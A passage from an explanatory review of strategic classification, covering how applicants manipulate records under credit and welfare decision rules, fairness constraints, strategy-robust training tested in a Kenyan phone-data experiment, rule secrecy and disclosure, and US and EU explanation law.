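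A lender that ignores manipulation can earn more with a fairness constraint than without one. Its thresholds are wrong because it chose them for records that had not been manipulated, and the constraint may by chance shift them in a profitable direction. In one calculation, an equal opportunity constraint raised the average return per Asian applicant from 0.181 to 0.201 and per white applicant from 0.396 to 0.397. A lender that knew about the manipulation could choose better thresholds directly.

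### Equal acceptance with unequal costs

Groups with equal acceptance rates can still bear unequal social burdens, so Keswani and Celis (2022), in *Addressing Strategic Manipulation Disparities in Fair Classification*, study the gap in burden between groups. They average the burden over qualified people in some cases and over everyone in the group in others.

When acceptance rates are equal and each point of score costs 1, the gap in burden is

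share rejected × (average shortfall of B's rejected members − average shortfall of A's)

Suppose a lender rejects 40% of applicants in each of two groups, A and B. Rejected applicants fall short of their group's threshold by 10 points on average in A and 25 in B. Averaged over all applicants in each group, the burden is 4 points for A and 10 for B, although the rule satisfies demographic parity exactly. In simulations with invented scores, the gap grew when the disadvantaged group's scores were more spread out, because its rejected members were then further from the threshold.

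Keswani and Celis took credit scores for about 116,000 white and 16,000 Black Americans and tried all 10,000 pairs of thresholds from 1 to 100. They assumed that raising a score by one point is equally hard for everyone. Among the pairs with nearly equal acceptance rates, the gap in burden ranged from 12 points in favour of Black borrowers to 30 points against them. The most accurate pair under their own constraint, which keeps the burden of Black borrowers no higher than that of white ones, was right 86% of the time, compared with 88% for the best pair without any constraint.

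They also used 2019 survey records on about 251,000 Californians to train rules that predicted who earned more than $50,000. They assumed that people could change their occupation, type of employer and working hours, and that every change was twice as hard for Black people as for white people.

| Constraint | Black acceptance rate minus white | Extra burden on Black people |
|---|---|---|
| None | −11 points | 2.23 |
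| Equal acceptance rates | +1 point | 1.12 |
| Equal burden | +24 points | 0.04 |

Equalising acceptance rates halved the gap in burden. Closing the gap completely required an acceptance rate for Black people 24 percentage points higher than for white people, so in this case no rule could satisfy both demographic parity and equal burden. Accuracy fell only from 84% to 82%. The 24-point difference depends on the assumption that costs differ by a factor of two, which nobody has measured.

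One objection is that an institution should not make manipulation easier for anyone. Keswani and Celis respond by treating manipulation as a way for people to correct a wrong decision. In their example, two people with the same income, card debt and credit limit each receive a $1,200 government payment. One puts all of it towards her card debt, while the other pays off $600 and saves $600. The first gets a better credit score, though both are about equally likely to repay a loan. They argue that if a score rewards such choices, it should at least not make the reward easier to get for one group than for another. Their constraint concerns only the difference between groups, so an institution worried about gaming could also meet it by raising the threshold for the advantaged group.

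The method requires only upper and lower limits on how fast the cost rises with each point, not a forecast of every applicant's behaviour. Even these limits would be hard to estimate, and if they were wrong, the burden would not be equal.

### Whether to publish the constraint

Applicants can respond to a fairness constraint only if they know about it. Lv, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Partial Fairness Awareness* that publishing the constraint and hiding it both do harm. In their model, an institution that ignored fairness would use a single threshold for everyone. The constraint raises that threshold for the advantaged group and lowers it for the other.

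Suppose the single threshold is 0.6, and the constraint changes it to 0.7 for group A and 0.5 for group B. If the institution publishes the new thresholds, members of A who can raise their scores to 0.7 do so, and the gap may reopen, as in Estornell and colleagues' reversal. If it keeps them secret, everyone aims for 0.6. Members of A who stop there are rejected, even if they are qualified, and members of B who reach 0.6 have raised their scores 0.1 more than they needed to.

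Lv and colleagues offer a proof that secrecy always reduces the number of qualified people accepted. The argument is convincing for group A but doubtful for group B, because it counts qualified members of B as lost even though people who aim for 0.6 would clear a threshold of 0.5. In the model, people can also truly improve when they raise their scores, so aiming too high could leave more members of B qualified.

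Their proposed compromise is to publish a list of constraints the institution might be using and hide which one it has chosen. It works as follows:

1. An applicant starts out thinking that each option is equally likely, for example no constraint, demographic parity, equalised odds (equal error rates of both kinds) and predictive parity (equal reliability of acceptances).
2. She changes her features in the way that gives her the best chance on average across the options, allowing for the cost.
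3. The institution accepts or rejects her.
4. She raises her estimate for the options that make this decision more likely, lowers it for the others, and applies again.

Lv and colleagues tested this with simulated applicants over 40 rounds. They used records on credit card default, income and diabetes, with men and women as the groups, and artificial data on mobile payments. The published list led to a smaller gap between groups, measured mainly by demographic parity, than a fully published constraint did, and it let in more of the qualified applicants than full secrecy did.

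The two benefits conflict, though. The theory guarantees that applicants eventually work out which constraint is in use, and they are then in the same position as if the institution had published it. In one set of runs with slow learners, the gap rose from 0.170 after five rounds to 0.188 after 40, while the share of qualified people accepted rose from 0.545 to 0.573. With the fastest learners, the gap was already 0.182 after five rounds and reached 0.196. Applicants in the main experiments were assumed to learn five times more slowly than the slowest learners in these runs.

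Forty rounds would also take a Georgian family four decades if it asked for a new poverty interview every year. But applicants may learn faster from each other than from their own attempts, which would shorten the period in which hiding the choice helps.

### Similar people, similar chances

Group measures don't show whether two people with nearly the same record are treated alike, and any fixed threshold treats some such pairs differently. *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification* addresses this by drawing the threshold at random. Suppose the institution in the two-group example draws a threshold evenly from between 0.55 and 0.65, announces it, and lets people respond. A member of B can add up to 0.1 to her score. If her true score is 0.50, she gets in when the threshold is 0.60 or lower, which happens half the time. If her true score is 0.49, she gets in 40% of the time.

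If the probability density of the threshold never exceeds L, the chance of acceptance changes by at most L per unit of score. Here L is 10, so a difference of 0.01 in score changes the chance by 0.1. The same kind of limit keeps the expected cost of responding similar for similar people. The institution can use linear programming, a standard optimisation method, to find the distribution of thresholds that gives the fewest errors within the limit.

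Randomising reduced unfairness in two experiments, both with assumed costs, but the loss of accuracy varied. Both experiments measured unfairness as the largest difference in the chance of acceptance between any two people, relative to how far apart their records were. The first drew 5,000 people from the distributions of credit scores among Black and white Americans. Randomising cut unfairness from 4.42 to 0.10, while the F1 score, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1, fell only from 0.986 to 0.975. In the second, which used 18,692 law school records, randomising cut unfairness from 3.16 to 0.56, but the F1 score fell from 0.680 to 0.587.

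Randomising did not reliably narrow the gaps between groups. The gap in acceptance rates by race stayed at about 36 percentage points in the credit data. In the law school data it rose from 44 to 48 points with a loose limit and fell to 35 with a tight one. An institution can add a group constraint to the same optimisation, but in the credit data, reducing the racial gap to 5 points lowered the F1 score to 0.756. Randomising also equalises only the chances of acceptance. If the draw in the example falls between 0.59 and 0.60, the person at 0.50 gets in and the person at 0.49 does not, although their chances were similar.

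When a fairness rule requires similar people to be treated alike, applicants can gain by copying people who were accepted. Lv, Mao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Independent Manipulation* that an applicant under such a rule does not need to know the threshold. She needs to find an accepted person with a similar record and change her own until the two are close enough to require the same decision. The usual game-theoretic model assumes that each person responds only to the rule, but here the best response also depends on which accepted people she can see.

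A strict version of the promise would also be unworkable. If any two people within 0.05 of each other must get the same decision, accepting someone at 0.60 means accepting someone at 0.55, then someone at 0.50, and so on down to the lowest score. Institutions can only keep the promise approximately, for example by using the random threshold.

Lv, Mao and colleagues train the decision rule on simulated applicants who, in each round of training, become more like the accepted people they can see. The researchers randomly vary which accepted people are visible, because an institution would not know whom applicants can see. They report that the resulting rules treated similar people more consistently, with competitive accuracy, on artificial and real datasets, though the imitation was simulated in both.

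## Training decision rules to anticipate manipulation

An institution that retrains a model uses records that people produced in response to its last rule, but it would do better with the records they will produce in response to its next one. It can forecast those records if it knows how people behave when nothing depends on their behaviour, and how much they would change it for a given reward. Björkegren and colleagues built such a forecast into the training of a decision rule, then tested the rule on people in Nairobi with real money at stake.

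### Fitting a rule to the records it will produce

As in the retraining simulation, the institution tries to give each person the right amount, y, such as a loan of the right size. It sets the amount by multiplying each of the person's features by a weight and adding the results. A person's natural behaviour, x, is what they would do if the rule ignored their behaviour. Changing a feature by d units costs ½cd², where c is the manipulation cost, so each further unit costs more than the one before.

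If the rule pays β for each unit, a person keeps going until the next unit would cost as much as it brings in. That happens at d = β/c, so the institution sees

recorded behaviour = x + β/c

If a decision rule pays 1 cent per text message and the cost parameter c is 0.5, a person sends 1/0.5 = 2 extra messages. When the rule uses several features, c becomes a matrix of costs, C, and the person's behaviour shifts from x to x + C⁻¹β, where β is the vector of rewards. C can also account for cases where changing one feature makes another easier to change.

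An ordinary regression picks the base amount α and the weight β that minimise the average of (y − α − βx)². The strategy-robust method replaces x with the forecast:

choose α and β to minimise the average of [y − α − β(x + β/c)]²

The weight now appears twice, because it determines both what the institution pays for a feature and how far people change it.

Some people manipulate their records more easily than others, so a high record may reflect skill at gaming instead of natural behaviour. This is harder to correct than manipulation that everyone finds equally easy. In that case, everyone would add the same amount to their record, and the institution could subtract it and make no more mistakes than before, although people would have wasted their effort.

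### Moving weight to the feature that is harder to fake

Suppose the right loan for each customer is 1.4x₁ + x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are unrelated and each has a standard deviation of 1. The manipulation cost is 4 for x₁ and 32 for x₂, so the more informative feature is also much easier to fake. Björkegren and colleagues use these weights and costs in a simulation. To simplify the arithmetic, suppose also that half the customers cannot manipulate either feature, and the other half do so at a twentieth of those costs.

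| Rule | Weight on x₁ | Weight on x₂ | Average squared error in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 1.40 | 1.00 | 54.3 |
| Same amount for everyone | 0 | 0 | 2.96 |
| Strategy-robust, without x₁ | 0 | 0.87 | 2.03 |
| Strategy-robust, both features | 0.38 | 0.75 | 1.39 |

Under the naive rule, customers who can manipulate raise x₁ by 7 units and receive about 10 too much. The lender would do better to ignore the records than to use this rule. The strategy-robust rule cuts the weight on x₁ by almost three-quarters and the weight on x₂ by a quarter. It keeps some weight on x₁ because the feature is still informative, and dropping it would raise the error by nearly half.

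LASSO, a common method that shrinks weights and drops the least useful features, drops features in the wrong order here. It selects features based on how well they predict in unmanipulated records, so it drops x₂ first as the penalty grows.

The lender gains from the strategy-robust rule, but some honest customers lose. The rule lowers the base amount by 0.54 to offset the manipulation it expects, so customers who cannot manipulate get 0.54 too little on average. Those with a high natural x₁ lose more. A customer who is 2 units above average on x₁ and average on x₂ should get 2.8 more than the average customer, but gets only 0.22 more if she cannot manipulate. A similar customer 2 units below average on x₁ gets a larger loan than he should. The naive rule gave both of them the right amount, at the lender's expense.

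### Paying Kenyans to change how they use their phones

The field experiment imitated digital credit, in which lenders approve small loans by applying a model to data on customers' phone use. In 2018, 27% of Kenyan adults had such a loan outstanding. Björkegren and colleagues cite a Bloomberg report of a fraudster who used 30 SIM cards to work out one lender's rule over several months, then took $30,000 in a day.

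Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so they paid people instead. With the Busara Center, a research organisation in Nairobi, they recruited 1,557 smartphone owners and installed an app that captured more than 1,000 facts about each person's phone use, such as the number of calls and the battery level. Participants received a new offer every Wednesday and their earnings by mobile money a week later. The experiment had these parts:

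1. In control weeks, participants received the same payment however they used their phones. These weeks showed their natural behaviour.
2. In other weeks, the researchers randomly chose one behaviour and a reward for it. For example, some participants earned 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call, up to 250 shillings. These weeks showed how easily people could change each behaviour.
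3. The researchers then trained naive rules with LASSO, and strategy-robust rules with the estimated costs. Each rule used at most three features.
4. In the final weeks, participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings if the app guessed, for instance, that they had a high income. Chance decided which rule the app used and whether the participant saw its formula, along with a calculator for working out earnings.

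Sending texts was the cheapest behaviour to change. The last column of the table applies the response formula to the estimated costs.

| Behaviour | Estimated cost | Extra actions a week for a reward of 1 cent each |
|---|---|---|
| Sending a text | 0.035 | 29 |
| Receiving a text | 0.037 | 27 |
| Making a call | 0.48 | 2.1 |
| Receiving a call | 1.11 | 0.9 |
| Getting texts from one more person | 6.04 | 0.2 |

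Behaviour that depends on other people is generally harder to change, and so are complicated patterns, such as how much a person's texting varies from day to day. The estimates for individual behaviours are rough. In a direct comparison, a reward of 1 cent per text led to an estimated 25 or so more texts a week, but the true effect could be zero. Across all the behaviours, though, there is strong evidence that people responded to the rewards. When the researchers paid for missed incoming calls, participants also sent more texts, perhaps to ask friends to ring them.

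### Errors with and without disclosure

The naive rule for income paid 0.63 cents for each call made and 0.07 cents for each text received, and deducted 0.40 cents for each text sent. The strategy-robust rule paid 0.54 cents per call and deducted 0.11 cents for each text sent. It also deducted 0.12 cents for each text sent or received in the evening, but otherwise ignored texts received.

Participants who saw the formula tended to act on it. Across all the rules, 75% of the estimated changes in behaviour went in the direction the rule rewarded, compared with 39% when the rule was hidden, although few of the changes were individually statistically significant. The next table shows the typical gap between what the app paid and what it should have paid (the root mean squared error), averaged over eight characteristics that the app predicted.

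| Rule | Hidden | Disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Strategy-robust | $3.71 | $4.13 |

Disclosing the naive rule raised its error by 23%. The disclosed strategy-robust rule had an error 9.3% higher than the hidden naive rule, which the researchers use as the baseline because institutions usually have such a rule. The strategy-robust rule performed about 11% worse when disclosed than when hidden.

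These figures come from the October 2025 draft. EconPapers, an index of economics research, lists the published article in the ninth 2026 issue of the *American Economic Review*. Björkegren and colleagues report the same four errors in its online appendix, dated 5 August 2026, so both percentages are unchanged.

A check in the appendix weakens the finding that disclosure increases errors. The researchers repeated the comparison without participants whom they had earlier paid to change a behaviour that the rule used. The disclosed errors were almost the same as in the full sample, at $4.68 for naive rules and $4.11 for strategy-robust ones, but the hidden errors rose to $5.12 and $4.41, so disclosure did not increase either rule's error in this smaller sample. The hidden errors are imprecise, and chance may explain the reversal. The evidence that strategy-robust rules do better once people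 can see them is firmer than the evidence on how much disclosure increases errors.

Even that advantage may be smaller elsewhere. One of the researchers' criteria for choosing characteristics was that the two methods produce clearly different rules, which they acknowledge favours cases where manipulation matters. For income alone, the disclosed strategy-robust rule had an error of $3.48, against $3.68 for the naive one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Phone use predicted income and intelligence test results weakly, explaining less than 3% of the variation in each. Paying everyone the same amount would have been nearly as accurate for either.

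The model was better at ranking rules than at predicting their errors. It predicted an error of $4.02 for disclosed strategy-robust rules, close to the actual $4.13, but $7.78 for disclosed naive rules, far above the actual $4.64. In the appendix, the researchers suggest that the method works mainly by avoiding weights that encourage manipulation, so an institution may not need precise estimates of manipulation costs.

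Opinions about costs may even be enough in some cases. The researchers asked 158 online workers and 13 experts to guess how Kenyans would respond to the rewards. The guesses correlated only loosely with the measured costs (0.30). In a simulation for income, rules based on the guesses achieved about four-fifths of the improvement achieved with the measured costs. For intelligence, they achieved none, but little improvement was possible.

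### Who loses when a feature counts for less

Neither the draft nor the appendix reports errors by group, although the researchers could have compared groups using the sex, education, income and household assets recorded in the intake survey. They did estimate that people who described their technical skills as advanced found manipulation 9% easier than others, and that a person at the 90th percentile of ability found it twice as easy as one at the 10th. Most of the variation was therefore unrelated to self-reported skill.

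By a rough calculation from the published costs, a typical participant who responded to the income rule as the model predicts would gain about 5 cents from the naive version and about 1 cent from the strategy-robust one. A 9% advantage would be worth less than half a cent under either version, on an average payment of more than $3, so on these figures unequal technical skill had little effect on anyone's payment. Larger stakes or a bigger difference in skill would widen the gap in payments, and more quickly under the naive version.

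Giving a feature less weight also affects people who never manipulated it. High earners in the sample tended to send fewer texts, and the naive rule paid someone who naturally sent 50 fewer than average about 20 cents for this. The strategy-robust rule paid about 5 cents if none of the 50 unsent texts would have been evening texts. Someone who sent 50 more than average lost correspondingly less under the strategy-robust rule.

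Many institutions instead leave out features that are easy to manipulate. Björkegren and colleagues simulated this by restricting LASSO to selecting from the half of the features that were hardest to change.

| Training method | Predicted error when disclosed, income | Predicted error when disclosed, intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Naive, all features | $3.88 | $4.99 |
| Naive, hardest half only | $3.60 | $4.99 |
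| Strategy-robust | $3.59 | $4.98 |

For income, leaving out the easily manipulated features achieved almost the whole gain without forecasting anyone's response, although the researchers needed their cost estimates to know which features to leave out. However, the average error can hide who is harmed by leaving features out. When Federal Reserve staff refitted their credit score without authorised-user accounts, authorised users with very few accounts of their own, for whom the removed accounts were a large part of the evidence, lost far more points than the average authorised user.

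Whether to discount an easily faked feature also depends on who manipulates. In another simulation, the right amount for each person depended partly on a quality that the records did not show. When people with more of that quality found manipulation easier, the naive rule's squared error fell from 24.6 on honest records to 20.5 in use. The strategy-robust rule reduced the error to 10.4 and gave the easily faked feature nearly as much weight as the naive rule did (1.88 against 1.96). When people with more of the quality found manipulation harder, the naive rule's error rose to 80.1. The strategy-robust rule cut the weight to 0.31 and had an error of 29.5.

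A poverty programme like Georgia's might be in the first situation, since the rural families who asked for new interviews were somewhat poorer than the rest. If so, ignoring livestock because families can hide it would remove one way for some needy families to get help. An agency could discover this only if it measured true need for some families and knew how easily they could change their records. The simulated institution knew how hard it was for each person to change their data, but no real institution does.

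### Using data less than it seems to deserve

The strategy-robust rule gives manipulable features less weight than the records seem to justify. Frankel and Kartik, in *Improving Information*, explain why an institution needs to commit itself to doing this. The argument needs only one record. Suppose the right loan for each customer equals her natural record, and natural records have a variance of 1. If the lender puts a weight of β on the record, a customer with gaming ability g raises hers by βg. Gaming ability also has a variance of 1 and is unrelated to the natural record, and the lender always sets its base amount so that the average loan is right. The average squared error is then

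(1 − β)² + β⁴

The first term is the harm from discounting honest differences between customers, and the second is the harm from rewarding gaming ability.

| Weight on the record | How the lender arrives at it | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fits the rule to honest records | 1.00 |
| 0.68 | Retrains until the weight stops changing | 0.32 |
| 0.59 | Chooses the best weight, allowing for the response | 0.29 |
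| 0 | Ignores the record | 1.00 |

At a weight of 0.59, customers manipulate less than at 0.68, so their records become more reliable. A regression fitted to those records gives a best weight of 0.74. If the lender switched to 0.74, its error would fall from 0.29 to 0.26 if customers did not respond, but rise to 0.37 once they did. The lender can therefore keep the advantage of 0.59 only by committing to it, even though a different weight will seem better each time its analysts check the data. Björkegren and colleagues warn of the same problem with their method, since ordinary training on records produced under a strategy-robust rule may lead away from that rule.

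Some institutions can make such a commitment because they alone set the rule. Frankel and Kartik's examples are Google's search results, Amazon's product rankings and governments that target benefits. Credit scores in lending and test scores in college admissions are different, because many institutions use the same score and compete for the same people. If every lender gave the score a weight of 0.59, people with high scores would be better risks than that weight implies, so one lender could win their business by offering them better terms. Others would follow until no lender could gain from changing its weight, which in the example happens at 0.68. Frankel and Kartik raise government policy and collusion as ways to make such a market more accurate, but collusion between lenders is usually illegal, so regulation is the realistic option.

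Lowering the weight from 0.68 to 0.59 also reduces the reward for a good natural record. A customer with average gaming ability and a natural record 2 units above average should get 2 more than the average loan, but she gets 1.36 more at the higher weight and only 1.18 more at the lower one. The benefit from having gaming ability one unit above average shrinks too, from 0.47 to 0.35. A group that finds manipulation hard therefore gains on average, but its strongest applicants can lose. If its members are one unit below average in gaming ability, the lower weight reduces loans for those whose natural records are more than about 1.3 units above average.

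### Rules that reward improvement

The strategy-robust formula assumes that the right amount y stays the same when people change their behaviour, so it treats every change as manipulation. This suited the Kenyan experiment, since sending fewer texts does not make anyone richer. It would suit credit-card utilisation less well. A lender that puts less weight on utilisation because cardholders can lower it by getting a higher credit limit also gives them less reason to pay down their debts.

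Another approach is to choose a decision rule that makes improvement more attractive than manipulation. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (Alhanouti and Naghizadeh, 2025) models people who can either manipulate or improve, where the two take different amounts of effort and either can fail. It identifies conditions under which an institution that anticipates this choice can both prevent manipulation and lead people to improve.

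In an invented example, acceptance is worth 1 to a credit applicant. Opening dummy credit accounts would cost her 0.2 and get her accepted 80% of the time, for an average net gain of 0.6. Paying down debt would cost 0.5 and work 90% of the time, for a gain of 0.4, so she opens the accounts. If the lender reduces the weight on the number of accounts until opening them works only half the time, the net gain from doing so falls to 0.3 and she pays down her debt instead.

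Paying down debt might cost an applicant with little spare money 0.95, which is more than she would gain from it, so she keeps opening dummy accounts after the change. If the lender reduces the weight further, until the trick works only 10% of the time, she gives up. This helps the lender if she would have defaulted, but if she would have repaid, the lender loses a good customer who could not afford the approved way of proving it. The subsidies for improvement in *To Give or Not to Give?* address this problem by lowering the cost of paying down debt.

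The lender must also know which changes are improvements. It could test this with an experiment like the Kenyan one, rewarding randomly chosen customers for changing a feature and checking whether they repay more reliably than others. The test lasts as long as the loans, and an institution that skips it may reward changes that only look like improvements.

### Gathering clean data

All these methods need some records that people have not altered, or true outcomes for people whom the current rule rejects. An institution can get this data by exploration, which means making some decisions to learn from them, even if another decision looks better at the time.

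The researchers observed natural behaviour during the control weeks in Kenya, but an institution that already has a rule in use cannot observe it directly. In the appendix, Björkegren and colleagues show how such an institution could estimate natural behaviour and manipulation costs together by randomly varying the weight on each feature. They also tested whether one observation per person would be enough by repeatedly drawing a single week for each participant. Averaged over many draws, the cost estimates almost exactly matched those from the full data. But an institution would have only one draw, and the estimated effect of technical skill varied widely between draws.

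Random weights give two people with identical records different amounts for no reason except research. Participants in Kenya agreed to this, but welfare claimants may have no choice. Data collected in a period when records do not count is clean only if people believe that they do not. In Indonesia, people seem to have denied owning televisions even in a survey that had no bearing on their benefits.

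Gathering true outcomes for rejected people can be expensive. In the example with groups A and B, a threshold of 0.65 rejects 450 of every 1,000 applicants in A and 550 in B, including 50 qualified members of B whose scores lie between 0.5 and 0.55. If the lender quietly accepted a random tenth of everyone it would have rejected, it would make 100 extra loans, of which only about 5 would be repaid. If it took the random tenth only from rejected applicants with scores of 0.4 or more, it would still find about 5 borrowers who repay, with 20 extra loans.

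The other 15 borrowers would default, and about 10 of them would be members of B, because more of B's rejected applicants have scores in that range. The lender would lose money, and the borrowers would end up with debts and damaged credit records. Random tax audits also burden honest taxpayers, but less severely.

The new outcomes would show that people with scores between 0.5 and 0.55 repay. But lowering the threshold to 0.5 on that evidence alone would backfire once applicants raised their scores in response, as it did in the retraining example. To choose a threshold between 0.6 and 0.7, where errors are lowest, the lender also needs to estimate how far each group can raise its scores.

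## Secrecy, explanation and verification

How well a strategy-robust rule works depends partly on what applicants know about it. An institution can keep the rule secret, as most lenders do, or explain some of it, as the law often requires. It can also check the records applicants submit. Each policy can favour one group over another, even when changing a record is equally hard for everyone.

### Why a hidden rule can backfire

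Keeping a rule secret may reduce gaming. Cheating on Colombia's poverty score surged after local officials received the formula, and in the Kenyan experiment the naive rule made larger errors when participants could see it. But people can often work out part of a secret rule. A German campaign asked the public to donate data so that it could reconstruct the credit agency SCHUFA's formula. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) cites this campaign and studies what happens when applicants guess a rule from the decisions they see around them.

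The institution in their model has already adjusted its rule for manipulation and expects people to respond to the real rule. In group A of the earlier example, a published threshold of 0.7 produces no errors, because everyone with a true score of 0.5 or more can reach it and nobody else will.

Suppose instead that the institution hides the threshold and people believe it is 0.69. Those who need to move stop at 0.69, and those who start between 0.69 and 0.7 do nothing because they think they already pass. The institution rejects them all, so a mistake of 0.01 excludes a fifth of the group, all of them qualified. A guess of 0.71 does much less harm. Only people who start between 0.50 and 0.51 lose out, because they think the threshold is too high for them to reach.

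Ghalme and colleagues call the increase in the error rate the "price of opacity". In this example it is 20 percentage points for the low guess and 1 point for the high one. Applicants could protect themselves by aiming above their best guess, but they would then spend more than necessary.

Secrecy can also make decisions more accurate. If the institution had ignored strategic behaviour and set a threshold of 0.5, and people had guessed 0.49, the unqualified ones would have stopped just short of the threshold and every decision would have been correct. In this example, secrecy causes errors when the threshold already accounts for strategic behaviour, but prevents them when it does not.

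The researchers tested the idea on 20,222 loan requests from Prosper, an American website where individuals lend to each other. They used Prosper's own risk scores as labels and let simulated applicants change six features, such as available credit and card utilisation. Each applicant learned the rule from a sample of other people's records and decisions. When the samples were small, the strategy-robust rule's error rate was about 9 percentage points higher than if the lender had published the rule. With samples of 4,096 people, it was still about 4 points higher.

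Applicants with little information suffered most. The hidden rule rejected about half of the qualified applicants who had seen only a few other cases and whom a published rule would have accepted. Prosper also had a social network, so the researchers could work out what particular borrowers might have learned from their contacts. One woman would have been approved on her true record, but all except one of her contacts had been refused, so she misjudged the rule, changed her record and was refused. Another woman could have gained approval by making reasonable changes to her record, but she had few contacts and wrongly concluded that the changes needed were too great. The records and the network are real, but the researchers computed how the borrowers would respond.

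### Learning the rule from friends

People tend to know others of a similar age, education and background, so different groups can form different ideas of the same rule. *Information Discrepancy in Strategic Learning* (Bechavod, Podimata and colleagues, 2021) models groups whose members see their peers' records and scores and use them to estimate the weight on each feature. They can learn a weight only if the feature varies among the people they know. If nobody in a group has had a mortgage, its members can't tell how much a mortgage counts. The model assumes that people do not spend effort on features they know nothing about, and that the changes they make are real improvements.

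Suppose a lender gives one feature a weight of 0.8 and another 0.6, and these weights match how much each feature contributes to an applicant's real quality. Changing a feature by d units takes ½d² of effort, so a person who knows a feature's weight raises the feature by an amount equal to that weight. Group A knows both weights, and its members improve their real quality by 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Group B knows only the second weight and improves by 0.6² = 0.36, although improvement takes the same effort in both groups.

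A lender that wanted the largest total improvement would put more weight on the feature both groups understand. In the model, the squares of the weights can add up to at most 1, and the total is largest with a weight of about 0.83 on the shared feature and 0.55 on the other. Group A then improves by 0.94 and group B by 0.50, so the total rises and the gap narrows. However, the lender loses accuracy because the weights no longer match what the features are worth.

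A rule chosen to maximise total improvement can still leave one group less qualified than before. Bechavod and colleagues construct an example in which changing one feature affects the cost of changing another, and the effect differs between groups. Neither group can end up less qualified if one group's costs are a fixed multiple of the other's. The same is true if everyone knows the rule and the institution uses the most accurate weights, which gives a lender that cares about its applicants a reason to disclose its rule.

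The researchers also calculated the effect using records of Taiwanese credit card customers, assuming that costs were equal and that people learned only from their own group. The gap in improvement was 0.34 between customers aged 25 or under and older ones, and 0.05 between those with a college education and those with only a high school education. The researchers chose the groups by guessing how people form social circles, so the figures show that the gap depends heavily on who learns from whom, but they don't measure its actual size in Taiwan.

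Institutions can also release partial information, as credit-scoring companies do when they describe roughly how much each type of information counts. Avasarala and colleagues treat this as telling each person the true weight plus some random error. If the true weight is 1, the typical error is σ and a person's cost is ½cd², someone who takes the information at face value has an average net gain of

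(1 − σ²) / 2c

With exact information, a group with a cost of c = 1 gains 0.50 and a group with c = 2 gains 0.25. When σ is 1, neither group gains anything. When σ is 1.5, the first group loses 0.63 and the second 0.31, because people who can change more easily make bigger changes in response to bad information. The gap in average scores is the same in all three cases, so the institution would not see this waste in its records.

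People who realise that the information is unreliable respond more cautiously. Avasarala and colleagues find that the gaps between groups then stay within bounds and are often smallest at an intermediate level of openness. This result and the one from Prosper support different conclusions, partly because the studies measure different things. A vague description may narrow the gap between groups even as more of the qualified people miss the threshold.

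### Misreading a rule in plain sight

Publishing a rule does not ensure that people respond to it well. *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification* (Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh, 2024) tested this in an online study in September 2024. The 100 American participants, recruited with quotas for education and gender, were asked to advise a relative applying to college. An AI system would score the application, and a bar chart showed the true weight of each part.

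Each participant had ten hours to divide between the parts of the application. The first four hours spent on any part raised its score by 5 points each, the next four by 2.5 points each, and any further hours by 1 point each. The researchers randomly assigned participants to see two parts (a résumé and a cover letter) or four (those two plus an interview and a LinkedIn profile), with weights that were either similar or very unequal.

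| What participants saw | Found the best answer | Average shortfall on the most important part |
|---|---|---|
| Two parts, similar weights | 21 of 27 | – |
| Four parts, similar weights | 14 of 25 | – |
| Two parts, unequal weights | 5 of 24 | 2.13 hours |
| Four parts, unequal weights | 1 of 24 | 4.11 hours |

With unequal weights, the best answer was to spend eight hours on the most important part. Its weight was so large that even the fifth hour there, which earned only half as many points, was worth more than the first hour on anything else. Most participants spread their time too evenly. In the version with four parts, 18 of 24 spent time on the LinkedIn profile, when the best answer was to spend none. When the weights were similar, those who answered incorrectly spent too much time on the résumé, which started with a lower score.

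The researchers paid participants by the hour and the relative was imaginary, so people with a real loan at stake might take more care. Each version also had only about 25 participants. Still, the task was easier than a real application because participants knew the exact weights and the return on each hour.

Ebrahimi and colleagues show that an institution can lose, rather than benefit, when people are bad at manipulation, because qualified people also misread the rule and fall short, while some unqualified people overshoot and get in. The study did not compare groups, but an adviser can correct such mistakes, so a published rule may still favour applicants who have someone like the estate agent who explained how to raise a credit score.

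### What the law requires institutions to explain

American law requires lenders to explain a refusal but not to disclose the whole decision rule. The main statute is the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issues the detailed rules under it in Regulation B. According to the CFPB commentary, a lender must disclose the principal reasons for turning someone down. Regulation B requires those reasons to be specific, so a lender cannot say only that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. The lender might say that she was using too much of her credit limit, but it need not publish the weight on that feature or the threshold she missed.

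Such a notice goes only to people who have applied. If applicants share what they learn with friends, groups with many past applicants will know more about the rule than groups with few.

Until July 2026, Regulation B also covered disparate impact, in which a practice treats everyone alike on its face but harms a protected group without sufficient business justification. A credit threshold that favours people who can easily raise their scores could lead to such a claim, even if the lender treats identical records alike and intends no harm. The law firm Venable's briefing *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) reports that the final rule states that the Act does not provide for disparate impact liability. When the rule took effect on 21 July 2026, CFPB had already stopped using disparate impact in its supervision and was looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination.

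CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* presents the amendments as clarifying what the statute requires, but civil rights groups disagree. Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, reports that the National Urban League and an association of Massachusetts community developers challenged the changes in federal court on 29 October 2026. Rouzer writes for the National Consumer Law Center, which is helping to represent the plaintiffs. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* counts this as the second such suit. Home loans are also covered by the Fair Housing Act, under which the Supreme Court accepted disparate impact claims in 2015.

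In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in fully automated decisions that seriously affect them. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that a SCHUFA credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) concerned a woman who was refused a €10-a-month mobile phone contract because of an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a complex formula alone would not be enough. It might be acceptable to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

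An applicant can learn from that kind of explanation what to change, whether by improvement or manipulation. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to the regulator or court, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the applicant's interest in an explanation. This particular right does not apply when an official makes a real decision of their own and uses the score as only one consideration.

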